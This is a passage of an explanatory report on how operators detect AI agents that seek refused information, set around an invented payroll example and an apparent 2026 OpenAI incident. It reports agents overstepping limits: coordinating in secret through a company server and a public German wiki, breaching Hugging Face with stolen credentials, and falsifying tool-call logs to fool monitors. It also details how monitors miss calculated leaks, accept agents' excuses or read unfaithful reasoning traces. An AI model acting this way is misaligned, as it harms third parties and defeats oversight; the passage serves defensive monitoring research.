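According to OpenAI, when the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents dealt with the failed server, they didn't know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered. Responders had identified a board eight days earlier, on 27 June, but that information didn't reach the people who decided whether the tests could resume.

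The signals also looked like different kinds of problem. One was an agent behaving oddly, another was a network scan, and the third began as an outage. OpenAI says such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that responding to it can take several specialist teams. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI repaired the server and closed the routes the agents had used. But the agents' habit of leaving each other messages was not a server fault, and it returned within two days of the rebuild.

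OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between runs. A shared register might also have helped. If the team that saw the board in May had recorded it under the package server's name, responders would probably have found the entry when they looked up the server in June and July. They would still have had to recognise its importance, which the responders on 27 June did not.

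### How outsiders linked the agents on a German wiki

Another group of OpenAI's agents used public websites to exchange messages, so people outside the company could also look for links between attempts. The main site was DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that anyone could edit. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, it had seen only about 20 edits in ten years. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that agents then made more than 15,000 edits. They shared answers and tips for the tests OpenAI was running on them.

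*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that agents began posting on 24 May and that a moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. About 13,000 edits followed in the week from 16 June. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July. The agents' messages suggest that their tasks had a time limit, so ready answers were valuable. Nobody has shown that the agents had been refused this information, so the case is about linking accounts rather than evading refusals.

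Researchers known as the Nightingale collective found the posts in late August and used several keys to link them:

- **Names.** About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". But anyone can choose such a name.
- **Network addresses.** ICT Business puts the share of agent edits that came from Microsoft's Azure cloud at 98.5 percent. OpenAI often uses Azure, but so do a great many other customers.
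- **Visits.** People or systems connected with OpenAI visited the wiki. Nolan writes that the agents stopped abruptly after these visits, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had noticed and shut them down. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* says only that employees visited after the activity.

If the visits came before the agents stopped on 22 June, someone at OpenAI probably knew about this group five days before the alert of 27 June. If they came afterwards, they show only that an employee later took an interest. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki.

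Together the three keys made a good case, though none would be convincing on its own. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed the agents were its own. This didn't establish how many agents there were. The posts carried 3,700 names, but an agent may have used several names or shared one.

Others then used the published posts to search for more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had an AI agent look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He belongs to a group of volunteers who say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these sites had only a handful of posts. Many had not been independently confirmed, and most had not been traced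 to a company.

Attempts can also be linked by a shared task. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) cites researchers who describe more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites from agents working on the same question about cancer statistics in Iowa. The shared question is stronger evidence of a link than a shared style, because few other people would have been discussing it on those sites at that time. A question that many people ask would be weaker evidence.

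Similar behaviour can also lead investigators to link agents that are unrelated. The wiki agents and the agents that attacked Hugging Face both improvised message boards in the same months to cheat on tests. But the researchers believe they were separate groups, because the wiki agents were allowed to use the web, and OpenAI says the two incidents were unrelated.

### What linking costs other users

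A monitor that links sessions has to collect information about people who have done nothing wrong. To find the eight sessions that accessed Ana's record, the operator has to log which records each of the 200 sessions accessed. Someone who asks an agent about an illness in one session and about sick pay in another may not want anyone to connect the two, even if each session is harmless on its own.

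The operator can replace account names with codes and let a reviewer identify the user only after an alert. This helps, but a list of records can identify a person without a name, much as a few characteristics singled out nearly every patient in Schlörer's medical database. Collecting less is safer, and the register only needs to record that a session touched a refused object, without a copy of the conversation.

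Logs can also expose third parties. Nolan describes a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that recorded the agents' requests, including their queries to an FBI crime database and one user's access key. The page helped a researcher link the activity, but anyone could read the key there.

Retention limits reduce these risks but also make related attempts harder to link. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, the records of 12 and 26 May would have been gone when the alert came on 27 June. Those logs came from internal tests without customers, so there was little privacy reason to delete them early. For customers' sessions, an operator could delete transcripts after a month and keep the much shorter register entries for as long as the refusals remain in force. A later match would still raise an alert, but a reviewer could no longer check whether the original refusal was genuine.

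### When two organisations each have half the evidence

Even keeping every log would not help if one organisation recorded the refusal and another recorded the second attempt. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Neither company knew yet that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

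OpenAI describes how it and Hugging Face connected their evidence on 20 July. After an alert about its own systems, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response. It had also found the same third-party account and the address of OpenAI's package server. The companies could therefore match their evidence by credential, server address and storage account, without exchanging whole transcripts.

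They could do this only because each had already found something wrong. For less obvious cases, an operator could attach a run identifier to every request its agents send, and the access owner could store it with each refusal. If the payroll service belonged to another firm, that firm could report that run 5512 was refused Ana's record on Monday, and the operator could check what related runs did next. Neither side would have to share its other logs. But the identifier would be lost if the agent sent its request through someone else's server, and an agent that used a stranger's credential without an identifier would look like an ordinary visitor.

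## How well do monitor models judge a whole trajectory?

Agents produce far more text than people can read, so once operators have gathered and linked the records of a run, they leave much of the judging to monitor models. How well a monitor model judges a run depends partly on how much of the run it reads, and when.

### One run, three monitors

Suppose the payroll office refuses to give an agent Ana's salary, and the refusal record uses the fact reading, so the agent may not work out the figure either. The agent's manager is allowed to see team budgets. The run (again invented) goes like this:

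| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests Ana's payroll record | Refused: "Individual salaries are closed to this account. Ask the payroll office." |
| 2 | Opens the published salary bands | Ana's grade earns 70,000 to 90,000 |
| 3 | Opens last year's budget for Ana's team | Five engineers, 340,000 in salaries |
| 4 | Opens the team's staff list | Ana has joined since then, and nobody has left |
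| 5 | Opens this year's budget for the team | Six engineers, 420,000 in salaries, no pay rises |
| 6 | Sends the manager an estimate | "The move would add 80,000 a year to your salary budget." |

No step is alarming by itself. Together, steps 3 to 5 give Ana's exact salary.

An action reviewer is a model that checks each action before it runs. It reads the instruction, the refusal record and the proposed action, but not the earlier results. It could block any of the six steps, but it has no reason to block step 5, because managers are allowed to read budgets. At step 6 its input includes the figure of 80,000 but not where the figure came from. The figure is also the middle of the published band, so an honest agent could have sent the same message.

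An end reviewer reads the whole trajectory once the run is over. It can subtract one budget from the other and see that the agent had enough information to calculate the salary. It still can't be sure that the agent did the subtraction rather than take the middle of the band, so it should pass the run to a person. The review happens too late to stop the agent from getting the information, and it can keep the estimate from the manager only if the operator holds the message until the review is finished.

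A running-notes monitor keeps a short summary of the evidence and updates it during the run. After step 4, its notes might read: "Refused: Ana's salary. The other five earn 340,000 together. Ana is the only newcomer." When the agent proposes step 5, the monitor can work out that this year's total would reveal the salary, and block the step or ask the payroll office. But a budget total looked unimportant at step 3, and if the monitor left the 340,000 out of its notes, step 5 looks as harmless to it as it does to the action reviewer.

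To compare costs, suppose the instruction and refusal record take up 500 words, each proposed action 100, each result 900, and the notes 300.

| Monitor | When it can intervene | Words read in 6 steps | Words read in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action reviewer | Before every action | 3,600 | 60,000 |
| End reviewer | After the run | 6,500 | About 100,000 |
| Running-notes monitor | Before every action | About 10,000 | About 180,000 |

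The running-notes monitor reads the most and also has to write its notes. It still uses far less compute than a monitor that rereads the entire run before every action, which would read about 5 million words in 100 steps.

The end reviewer looks efficient only when it can read the whole run at once. Most of the transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The AI agents that read them for Greenblatt and the two METR staff members often managed large trees of further agents. An end review on that scale presumably relies on summaries too, and these can leave out the 340,000 in the same way.

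No published study seems to compare all three designs on runs that follow a refusal. The tests on misuse tasks split into steps suggest that reading more of the run helps, but most of those tasks contained a step that looked bad by itself.

### Checking calls first and confirming later

An operator can also combine the designs. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) describes a guard that checks each tool call in a finished run. For each possible violation, the guard model has to quote the policy clause and the evidence, and ordinary software verifies that the quoted text appears in the input. The same model then reviews each possible violation and drops it if, for example, the rule was optional or didn't apply to that agent. The guard flags the run if at least one possible violation remains.

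The second look matters because small error rates per call add up over a trajectory. The tests used 114 trajectories from the VIOLA dataset, with 1,709 calls in total, or about 15 per trajectory. If a guard wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent calls, independently of each other, it would flag about 14 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁵) of innocent trajectories of that length.

But confirmation can only clear calls that the first check flagged. In the payroll run, every call would probably pass that check, leaving nothing to confirm. Requiring monitors to quote evidence has a similar limit, because a genuine quotation proves that the text is in the log but not that it supports the verdict. In the payroll run, a monitor would need to quote two budgets and explain the subtraction. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) compares monitors that only give a verdict with monitors that must also quote exact excerpts, to find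 out whether quoting affects accuracy and oversensitivity.

### What OpenAI's action reviewer would have caught

The reviewer model in OpenAI's Codex is an action reviewer in everyday use. OpenAI states in its documentation that the model "only evaluates actions that ask to cross a boundary", meaning the edge of the sandbox. In OpenAI's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. If the shared drive with the budgets were inside the sandbox, the model would not review any of steps 2 to 5.

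Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer does well on the actions it sees. It denied 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, for instance by transferring data or weakening security settings. On a hard set of monitoring tests, it rejected at least one action in 96.1 percent of trajectories. It also approved 99.1 percent of a set of real requests from inside OpenAI that users had approved. The remaining 0.9 percent is only a rough estimate of its false alarm rate, because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. The software around the reviewer also stops a run after repeated denials, which gives the system a little memory that it otherwise lacks.

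OpenAI also tried the reviewer on some of the runs involved in the Hugging Face break-in. According to its technical report on the break-in, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested in these "preliminary experiments". That is encouraging, but OpenAI makes the reviewer. The report doesn't include the number of runs or actions, or the number of harmless actions the reviewer would also have flagged.

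The reviewer wasn't running during the break-in, so nobody knows what the agents would have done after a denial. They might have stopped, or tried something the reviewer would have approved. The dangerous actions in those runs also included breaking into another company's servers, which is much easier to catch than the payroll run because it looks bad even without context.

OpenAI has acknowledged a related gap in a different system, which monitors its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company said this monitor had surfaced cases that people would probably have missed, but that it can't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses on open-ended real traffic.

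### Monitor models that adopt the agent's view

Greenblatt and the METR staff used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis when they investigated the same break-in. But they found that when it reviewed whole transcripts, it "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent".

In their example, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The model that wrote up the episode didn't clearly state that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the case, it replied that the first write-up may have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the message board and, as far as it knew, perhaps from the repository's owner. The board's approval had come from other agents taking part in the attack.

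The investigators didn't measure how often this happened, and they asked for reconstructions and summaries rather than a yes-or-no verdict. Better prompts helped somewhat, but the investigators thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They were also concerned that GPT-5.6 Sol was partly reviewing its own behavior, since about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on it. They noticed no lies in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected any.

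Monitor models also missed some cases for reasons other than sympathy. Agents had falsified their transcripts by replacing part of the software that ran their tool calls, so that the log showed one command while the computer ran another. A monitor that trusts such a log is judging an inaccurate record of the run. When monitor models searched for falsified entries, they missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. The investigators attributed these misses mostly to complexity, since much of the falsification happened in background processes.

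These findings are compatible with OpenAI's. Its action reviewer makes one narrow decision about one proposed action, while the analysis models read millions of words in which agents explained why their plans made sense. Reading more gives a monitor more evidence, but also more of the agent's excuses. In the payroll run, the agent might write at step 5 that managers are allowed to see budgets, and a careless monitor could accept this because it is true, even though it answers the wrong question.

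The monitor's running notes could make this worse. If it writes "agent is checking whether the team can afford Ana" at step 3, every later check starts from that explanation. It is probably safer to record calls and results separately from the agent's reasons, and to treat the reasons as claims to check. The next section covers the harder question of whether the monitor should see the agent's private reasoning at all.

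### Checking what the agent acquired

Software can avoid the problem of excuses by ignoring the agent's reasons and checking only what data the agent received. *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of 1,182 cases with fixed scope, uses software to compare every tool result with a list of sensitive items outside the task's scope.

The agents had eight tools, including a database query, a document reader and a message sender, and could take at most six steps. Each step was a short program that could call several tools. In every case, the agent could finish the task without accessing anything out of scope. There were seven kinds of forbidden material, including unrelated files, records older than the task needed, and extra fields. For example, an agent that needed two blood values could request just those two or the patient's whole record, including the home address.

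Afterwards, the team took away each agent's tools and asked it a pointed question about the sensitive item. A judge model decided whether the answer disclosed that item.

| Agent's model | Tasks completed | Acquired out-of-scope data | Disclosed a sensitive item when questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 16.0% | 28.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 46.6% |
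| Qwen3 4B | 71.3% | 10.6% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.5% | 18.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.0% | 21.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8% | 27.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 51.9% |

Agents that completed more tasks also tended to acquire more than they needed, with GPT-5.1 as a partial exception. An agent that gives up early acquires little, so a low acquisition rate isn't always a sign of restraint. When Zhang and colleagues counted only completed tasks, the rate rose for every model.

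The paper's breakdown of outcomes implies that Claude Sonnet 4 kept the sensitive item out of its main answer in about 64 percent of the cases where it had acquired out-of-scope data. A check of tool results caught those cases, which a check of answers would have missed.

Questioning the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for judging its trajectory. All ten models disclosed items more often than they had acquired them, which is possible because a pointed question can prompt a correct guess or an inference from permitted data. For the smallest Llama model, about two thirds of the disclosures came without any detected acquisition. An overseer who asked it about a refused fact and got the right answer would often be wrong to conclude that the model had looked for it.

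Over-acquisition resembles seeking information after a refusal because in both, the agent obtains information outside a boundary that someone else has set. In the 163 cases that come closest, a file's name and description marked it as confidential before the agent opened it. But the agent opened the file on its first attempt, so it never had to find another route.

The motive is probably different as well. In *PrivacyPeek*, the agent can finish the task without the forbidden data and takes it mostly out of carelessness. After a refusal, the agent often lacks something it needs, or thinks it needs. The benchmark also counts only data that reached the agent, whereas a monitor of refused agents should also detect failed attempts. Its rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents evade refusals.

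The checking method applies here better than the rates do. An operator could put the refused items on the list and compare each later tool result with it. This would catch a saved copy of Ana's record. Because no tool returned the 80,000 in the payroll run, the check would catch that case only if someone had also listed the two budgets as a forbidden combination.

### What a fair test would need

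A fair test of monitors would start with a real refusal in the log, including its wording and scope. Otherwise a monitor could do well just by recognising sensitive topics.

The runs should then continue along several routes to the refused information, such as a saved copy, a colleague, a reworded query and a calculation from permitted figures. A monitor may catch every use of a saved copy but miss every calculation, and a single average would hide that. Someone who knows what the access owner meant to protect would have to label whether the agent respected the refusal in each run. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* recommends that such labels allow for several legitimate plans, and that a benchmark count blocked requests, actual violations and wrongly rejected plans separately.

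Each violation also needs innocent runs that closely match it. Two versions of the payroll run show what these could look like:

- The steps stay the same, but the refusal covers only the payroll file. Calculating the salary is then allowed, and a monitor that flags both versions has ignored the scope.
- The refusal stays the same, but two engineers have joined since last year. The budgets then reveal only what the two earn together, and a monitor that flags both versions hasn't done the sums.

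None of the public benchmarks discussed here meets all these conditions, though several meet some of them. *Permission Denied* has many logged denials on ordinary tasks, and its agents looked hard for other routes. In 200 restricted runs of two tasks, the extra cost came almost entirely from workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding substitute data. But its file restrictions stop agents from changing files, not from reading them, and it doesn't label whether a workaround went against a refusal.

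*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* also included a control group that did the task without the notice barring agents, which makes for a clean comparison. But every agent shown the notice stopped every time, unless the prompt claimed that the owner had authorised the work. A test of monitors also needs runs in which agents misbehave.

*AgentBoundary* (2026) offers the best template for matched runs. It builds families of four related tasks with the same tools. In one task, the forbidden action is fairly explicit. Another keeps the suspicious details but supplies the missing permission or some other fact that makes the action appropriate. However, it tests whether agents refuse too much and doesn't test whether monitors can tell the runs apart. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) has monitors score planned sequences of steps from 0 to 100 for unethical conduct in general, including plans in which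 each step looks reasonable. But a plan to read two budgets is hardly unethical in itself, and is a problem only because of the refusal.

*PrivacyPeek* has the scope labels that *Permission Denied* lacks, so a new test set could combine the two by taking *PrivacyPeek*'s cases, making the forbidden data useful for the task, having a server refuse requests for it, and leaving other routes to it open. The set would also have to be large, because a monitor with a true false-positive rate of 1 percent has a 0.99ⁿ chance of flagging none of n innocent runs, and that chance falls below 5 percent only at 299 runs. A monitor that flagged none of 114 innocent runs, the total number of runs in the VIOLA test, could still flag 2.6 percent of innocent runs in normal use.

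## What can a reasoning trace prove about an agent's intent?

The tool calls in the payroll run can't show whether the agent subtracted one budget from the other or took the middle of the salary band. A line in its reasoning trace such as "420,000 minus 340,000 leaves 80,000 for Ana" would be evidence that it subtracted.

A reasoning trace can help show whether an agent noticed a refusal, understood what it covered, and chose its next step to get around it. A log of actions is often not enough to establish this. The agent intended to circumvent the refusal only if all three are true. It may instead have overlooked a refusal in the middle of a long tool result, or noticed it but assumed it applied to only one server.

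*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction for coding agents that cheat on tests. An agent's commands and edits may reveal an invalid action without showing whether the agent knowingly exploited a weakness in the test. A reasoning trace can also preserve evidence of a failed attempt that left an ordinary-looking action log.

An operator doesn't need to know an agent's intent to stop a disclosure. If the agent has estimated a salary it was refused, the operator should withhold the estimate whatever the agent's reason for making it. Intent matters more for deciding what to fix. An agent that misread the refusal needs a clearer one, while an agent that understood it and carried on may need tighter permissions or retraining.

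### Four grades of evidence

Suppose the payroll server has told the agent that individual salaries are closed to it, and the agent then opens the saved copy of the payroll file. Just before that, it might have written any of these invented lines:

| Grade | What the agent wrote | What an overseer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit plan | "Payroll has closed Ana's salary to me. The saved copy skips that check, so I'll read it there." | The agent registered the refusal, knew that it covered the salary, and chose the copy to get round it |
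| Acknowledgement followed by an excuse | "Payroll refused this, but my manager needs the estimate today and it's only one number." | The agent registered the refusal, probably knew that it applied, and went on |
| Goal stated without mention of the refusal | "I still need Ana's salary. The reporting folder may have it." | The agent was looking for the refused information, but may have overlooked or forgotten the refusal |
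| Silence | "Opening the next file." | Nothing about intent, so the case rests on the actions |

When an agent's reasoning trace includes an excuse for seeking information it was refused, the wording can show whether the agent thought the refusal applied. An agent that writes "My manager needs it today" is accepting that the refusal applies. If it writes "Payroll closed the server, not the reporting folder", it is claiming that the refusal doesn't cover the folder, which could be an honest mistake about the scope. Reviewers can then check the refusal record to see whether that reading was reasonable.

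Even an explicit plan is weak evidence if the agent didn't follow it, because agents write down many options and drop most of them. The overseer should look for a plan that describes the route the agent then took, and quote it together with the matching tool call.

### What agents wrote during the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 transcripts that Greenblatt and the two METR staff members studied contain examples of the first three grades. Hugging Face kept blocking the proxies through which one agent tried to connect. The agent concluded that the site's detection was broad and made an explicit plan to get past the block by trying proxies that might look like home internet connections. Another agent acknowledged that hacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then gave an excuse for doing it anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

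The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers had written about retrieving other agents' hidden logs, which might contain useful ideas. The published passage doesn't mention permission, so it establishes only a goal. Analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and most of the motives they found also establish only a goal. They tagged 97 of the 100 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other runs. An agent can have either motive without knowing that the material is off limits.

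The investigators found strong evidence that agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." They found no case where an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. But recognising the boundary rarely stopped an agent. One refused to take part because the activity looked malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none of them did.

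These findings are limited because the investigators checked whether agents recognised the scope of their task in only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, and relied on a model that tended to accept the agents' excuses. The agents were also usually recognising the limits of their task, rather than a refusal by an access owner.

In one case, an agent's action would look proper without its reasoning trace. The agent wanted access to a restricted dataset and submitted a request, as the site requires, but from a stolen account. According to the trace, it chose this account over another because the account looked more established and so more likely to win approval. The access owner would have seen a request from an ordinary user.

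The agents were surprisingly open in their reasoning, given how much effort they put into falsifying their tool calls. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts, yet seemed uninterested in hiding their thoughts from it. OpenAI also describes the models as "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the graders. The investigators don't know why, but they suggest one possible reason is that OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning traces, which the next section covers.

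### How much does a trace help a monitor?

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning could be "far more effective" than watching its actions and outputs alone. The agents in that work cheated on coding tasks, and GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini even though o3-mini was the stronger model.

In work done with OpenAI, METR (2026) measured the difference more directly. METR gave agents a main software task and told them to complete a side task without alerting a monitor. The six main tasks included finding a vote count on Wikipedia, and the nine side tasks included copying a phrase to a file and installing a package with a known security flaw. METR showed the monitor the main task and the transcript, but not the instructions for the side task. It set each alert threshold so that the monitor flagged 5 percent of innocent runs.

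Monitors caught an average of 52 percent of the runs in which GPT-5 completed the side task when they couldn't see its reasoning, and 80 percent when they could. (METR's opening summary gives the gain as more than 50 percentage points, which doesn't match these results.) Access to the reasoning made less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Monitors saw only summaries of Claude's reasoning, but that may not explain the smaller difference, because they also caught Claude very often without the summaries.

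When GPT-5 served as the monitor, it tended to miss runs where the agent could do most of the side task in its reasoning and only had to write a short answer to a file. The payroll run is similar, since an agent can subtract one budget from another in its reasoning. In a different run, o3-pro had to copy a set phrase to a file. It first tried the phrase as a password guess in its main task, then noted it in the file as a candidate password. Every monitor gave the run a low suspicion score.

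A trace would probably add less after a refusal than these results suggest. METR gave the agents a secret assignment, which their reasoning often mentioned outright, and didn't prompt or train them to conceal their reasoning. A refused agent has no such assignment, so its trace may contain nothing as clear. The study also had only six main tasks, and both agents are now more than a year old.

How much a trace adds depends on what the actions already reveal. *A False Average* (2026) found that about 77 percent of hacks could be identified from the commands alone, and about 23 percent only from the reasoning. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the trace helped when an agent revealed its side task in its reasoning but not in its tool calls. When an agent seeks information it was refused, the share of attempts visible only in the reasoning may well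 be higher, since opening a spreadsheet looks far more innocent than most hacks.

A monitor's success with a trace also proves little without comparison to a method that doesn't use the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that if a simple rule that reads only the final answer does equally well, the test hasn't shown that the trace helped.

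### Would trace monitoring have stopped the break-in?

OpenAI makes a much larger claim in its technical report, that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day before" the agents breached Hugging Face. At the time of the attack, OpenAI had concentrated its trace monitoring on internal coding work rather than research runs like these.

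The timing is plausible because agents had reached the open internet on 8 July, three days before the breach. But this is OpenAI's own untested reconstruction. OpenAI doesn't say which activity would have triggered the page, or how many harmless runs would also have triggered one. Greenblatt and the METR staff did not see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their investigation.

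Even if the claim is right, the monitors' results may not be due to the reasoning trace. OpenAI's monitors also read tool calls and sequences of activity, and the company hasn't said how well they would have done without the reasoning. An early alert also helps only if people stop the test, which they did not do after the scanning alert of 27 June. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

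### Traces that leave out the cause

The main objection to trace evidence is that a model may write a plausible account that omits the real reasons for its actions. Researchers distinguish between faithful and monitorable traces. A trace is faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines a trace as monitorable if a monitor can use it to determine whether the model is taking dangerous actions. A monitor can still catch a dangerous action from an unfaithful trace if the trace contains enough information, while a faithful trace can be too cryptic to use.

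Researchers test whether reasoning traces omit a cause by giving a model the same question with and without a hint that points to one answer. When the model's answer follows the hint, they check whether the trace mentions the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), which analyses a measure of this kind that Guan and colleagues proposed in 2025, counts an outcome as caused by the hint only if it happens with the hint and would not have happened without it.

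That condition is hard to check for a single run. Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times without a hint and picks answer B 20 times. With a hint pointing to B, it picks B 50 times out of 100. If those rates are typical, the hint caused at least 30 of the 50 B answers and perhaps all of them. If 25 of those 50 traces correctly cite the hint as the cause, then between 5 and 25 of the other 25 omit it even though it caused the answer, and the researchers can't tell which ones.

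Models sometimes leave information out of the final answer that they state in the trace. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times before writing each word. Monitors that saw only final answers did much worse than monitors that saw the reasoning. In several examples, a small model stated the link between its answer and the hint in its reasoning but left it out of the final answer. These examples were chosen as illustrations, and the paper does not present them as evidence of deliberate concealment.

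Hint tests also measure something narrower than intent. Suppose the agent that wrote the explicit plan to read the saved copy would also have opened it if the payroll server had crashed and there had been no refusal. By the definition in *Learning to Be Monitored*, the refusal didn't cause the agent to open the copy. But the agent knew about the refusal and deliberately bypassed it, which is what the payroll office cares about.

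### When the work is too hard to do silently

Defenders of trace monitoring reply that a model can omit a simple influence from its trace, but can't easily omit reasoning it needs to complete its task. The model has to write out a long calculation or a plan with many steps somewhere, so the trace should be most informative when the agent's task is difficult.

In a 2025 experiment by Emmons and colleagues, as METR (2025) describes it, models had to solve hard science questions in one subject while making their reasoning look as if it belonged to another. Two Gemini models couldn't fool the monitor without a significant loss of accuracy. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites theoretical support from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who put a limit on how much step-by-step computation a transformer, the usual design for language models, can do without writing it down.

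The same paper describes models that solved school arithmetic problems correctly while their written working was wrong. Their accuracy collapsed only when the problems got large, which fits the idea that large problems require a trace. But even when the model needed the trace, the derivation a monitor reads in it could still be wrong.

An agent can get around some refusals without writing out any reasoning. It can open a saved copy of a refused file, and it can probably subtract 340,000 from 420,000 to get a withheld figure. It is more likely to need written reasoning when it has to work out which combination of permitted statistics isolates one person, or plan an intrusion over several days, but such work usually leaves a long record of actions as well. An agent can therefore leave the trace blank most easily in short, ordinary-looking cases, where a monitor has the fewest other clues.

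### Alarming words and clean traces

Monitors can also misread what a trace does contain. Programmers often write "bypass the cache", "work around the date bug" or "force the install", and agents have learned to write the same way. A monitor that searches for such words will flag a lot of ordinary debugging. Honest agents also use these words after real refusals. An agent that is blocked from one package archive and switches to an approved one may well call this a workaround.

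When a reasoning trace says the agent wanted to "bypass" something, the word matters less than what the agent wanted to bypass. The monitor should identify what that was, who put it there and why, and whether the agent then bypassed it. A cache, for example, is there to speed up a program, not to keep the agent out. An agent can also describe a forbidden step in harmless words, as GPT-5.6 Terra did with the locked file.

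The opposite mistake is to let a clean trace excuse a suspicious act. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a missing admission may mean that the trace is incomplete, misleading or silent. If the agent opens the saved copy after the refusal, the monitor should raise the same alert whether the trace is reassuring or empty. A reviewer should still check a reassuring explanation. If the agent in the payroll run wrote that it had used the middle of the salary band, the reviewer should ask why it also opened two years of team budgets and a staff list. The manager may also have asked for the team's total cost, which the instruction would show.

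### What is left when an outsider can't read the trace

Access owners and regulators rarely see an agent's raw reasoning. They may get a summary, which can leave out the words that decide the grade. "The agent looked for another source for the salary" is a fair summary of the first three invented lines in the table, but it doesn't show whether the agent had the refusal in mind. If the summary includes a claim that the agent "decided to evade the refusal", the reader is relying on the judgement of whoever wrote it, which may be another model.

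The public evidence from the July transcripts has also been filtered. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited the published report to thirty, so it paraphrases many of the others. An outside overseer that can't get the whole trace could ask the operator for the exact text from the refusal to the disputed action, along with the tool calls. The operator would have much less to hand over, but could still leave out an earlier passage that mattered.

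*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* proposes that anyone making a claim about oversight should specify the property claimed, how much of the reasoning they had access to, what material they examined, and how the evidence supports the claim. This matters in the Medicare case, where Marles's remark that the agent chose to "scale the fence" is a claim about intent. The public record contains OpenAI's summary of what the agent did but no reasoning trace. It can support a claim that the agent got non-public files without authorisation, but hardly one about what the agent understood.

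*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) suggests what developers could tell outsiders about a monitoring system as a whole. It treats the monitor's detection rate as the most important measure, because a model can score well on every measure of trace quality and still evade monitors. Even a good detection rate doesn't establish intent in a particular run, but knowing the rate helps outsiders decide how much to rely on an operator's report that it found no evidence of evasion.

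An overseer can infer some intent from actions alone. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* mainly used monitors that saw no traces, because reasoning may be unavailable or unfaithful. False statements are probably the best evidence. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for labelling the malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary network diagnostics. Disguising a stolen token after a scanner has rejected it is almost as strong evidence. Opening a saved copy soon after a refusal is much weaker evidence, because an agent that never noticed the refusal would leave the same record.

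## Does training make reasoning traces less reliable as evidence?

If an agent opens a saved copy of data it was refused and its reasoning trace doesn't mention the refusal, the agent may have overlooked the refusal. It may also have learned in training to leave such details out of the trace.

Developers train agents largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (often another model) scores each attempt, and training makes whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely, including what it wrote in its trace. If the grader deducts points whenever an agent writes that it is seeking refused information, the agent can avoid the deduction by giving up the search or by continuing it without writing about it.

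### Four outcomes and what each one earns

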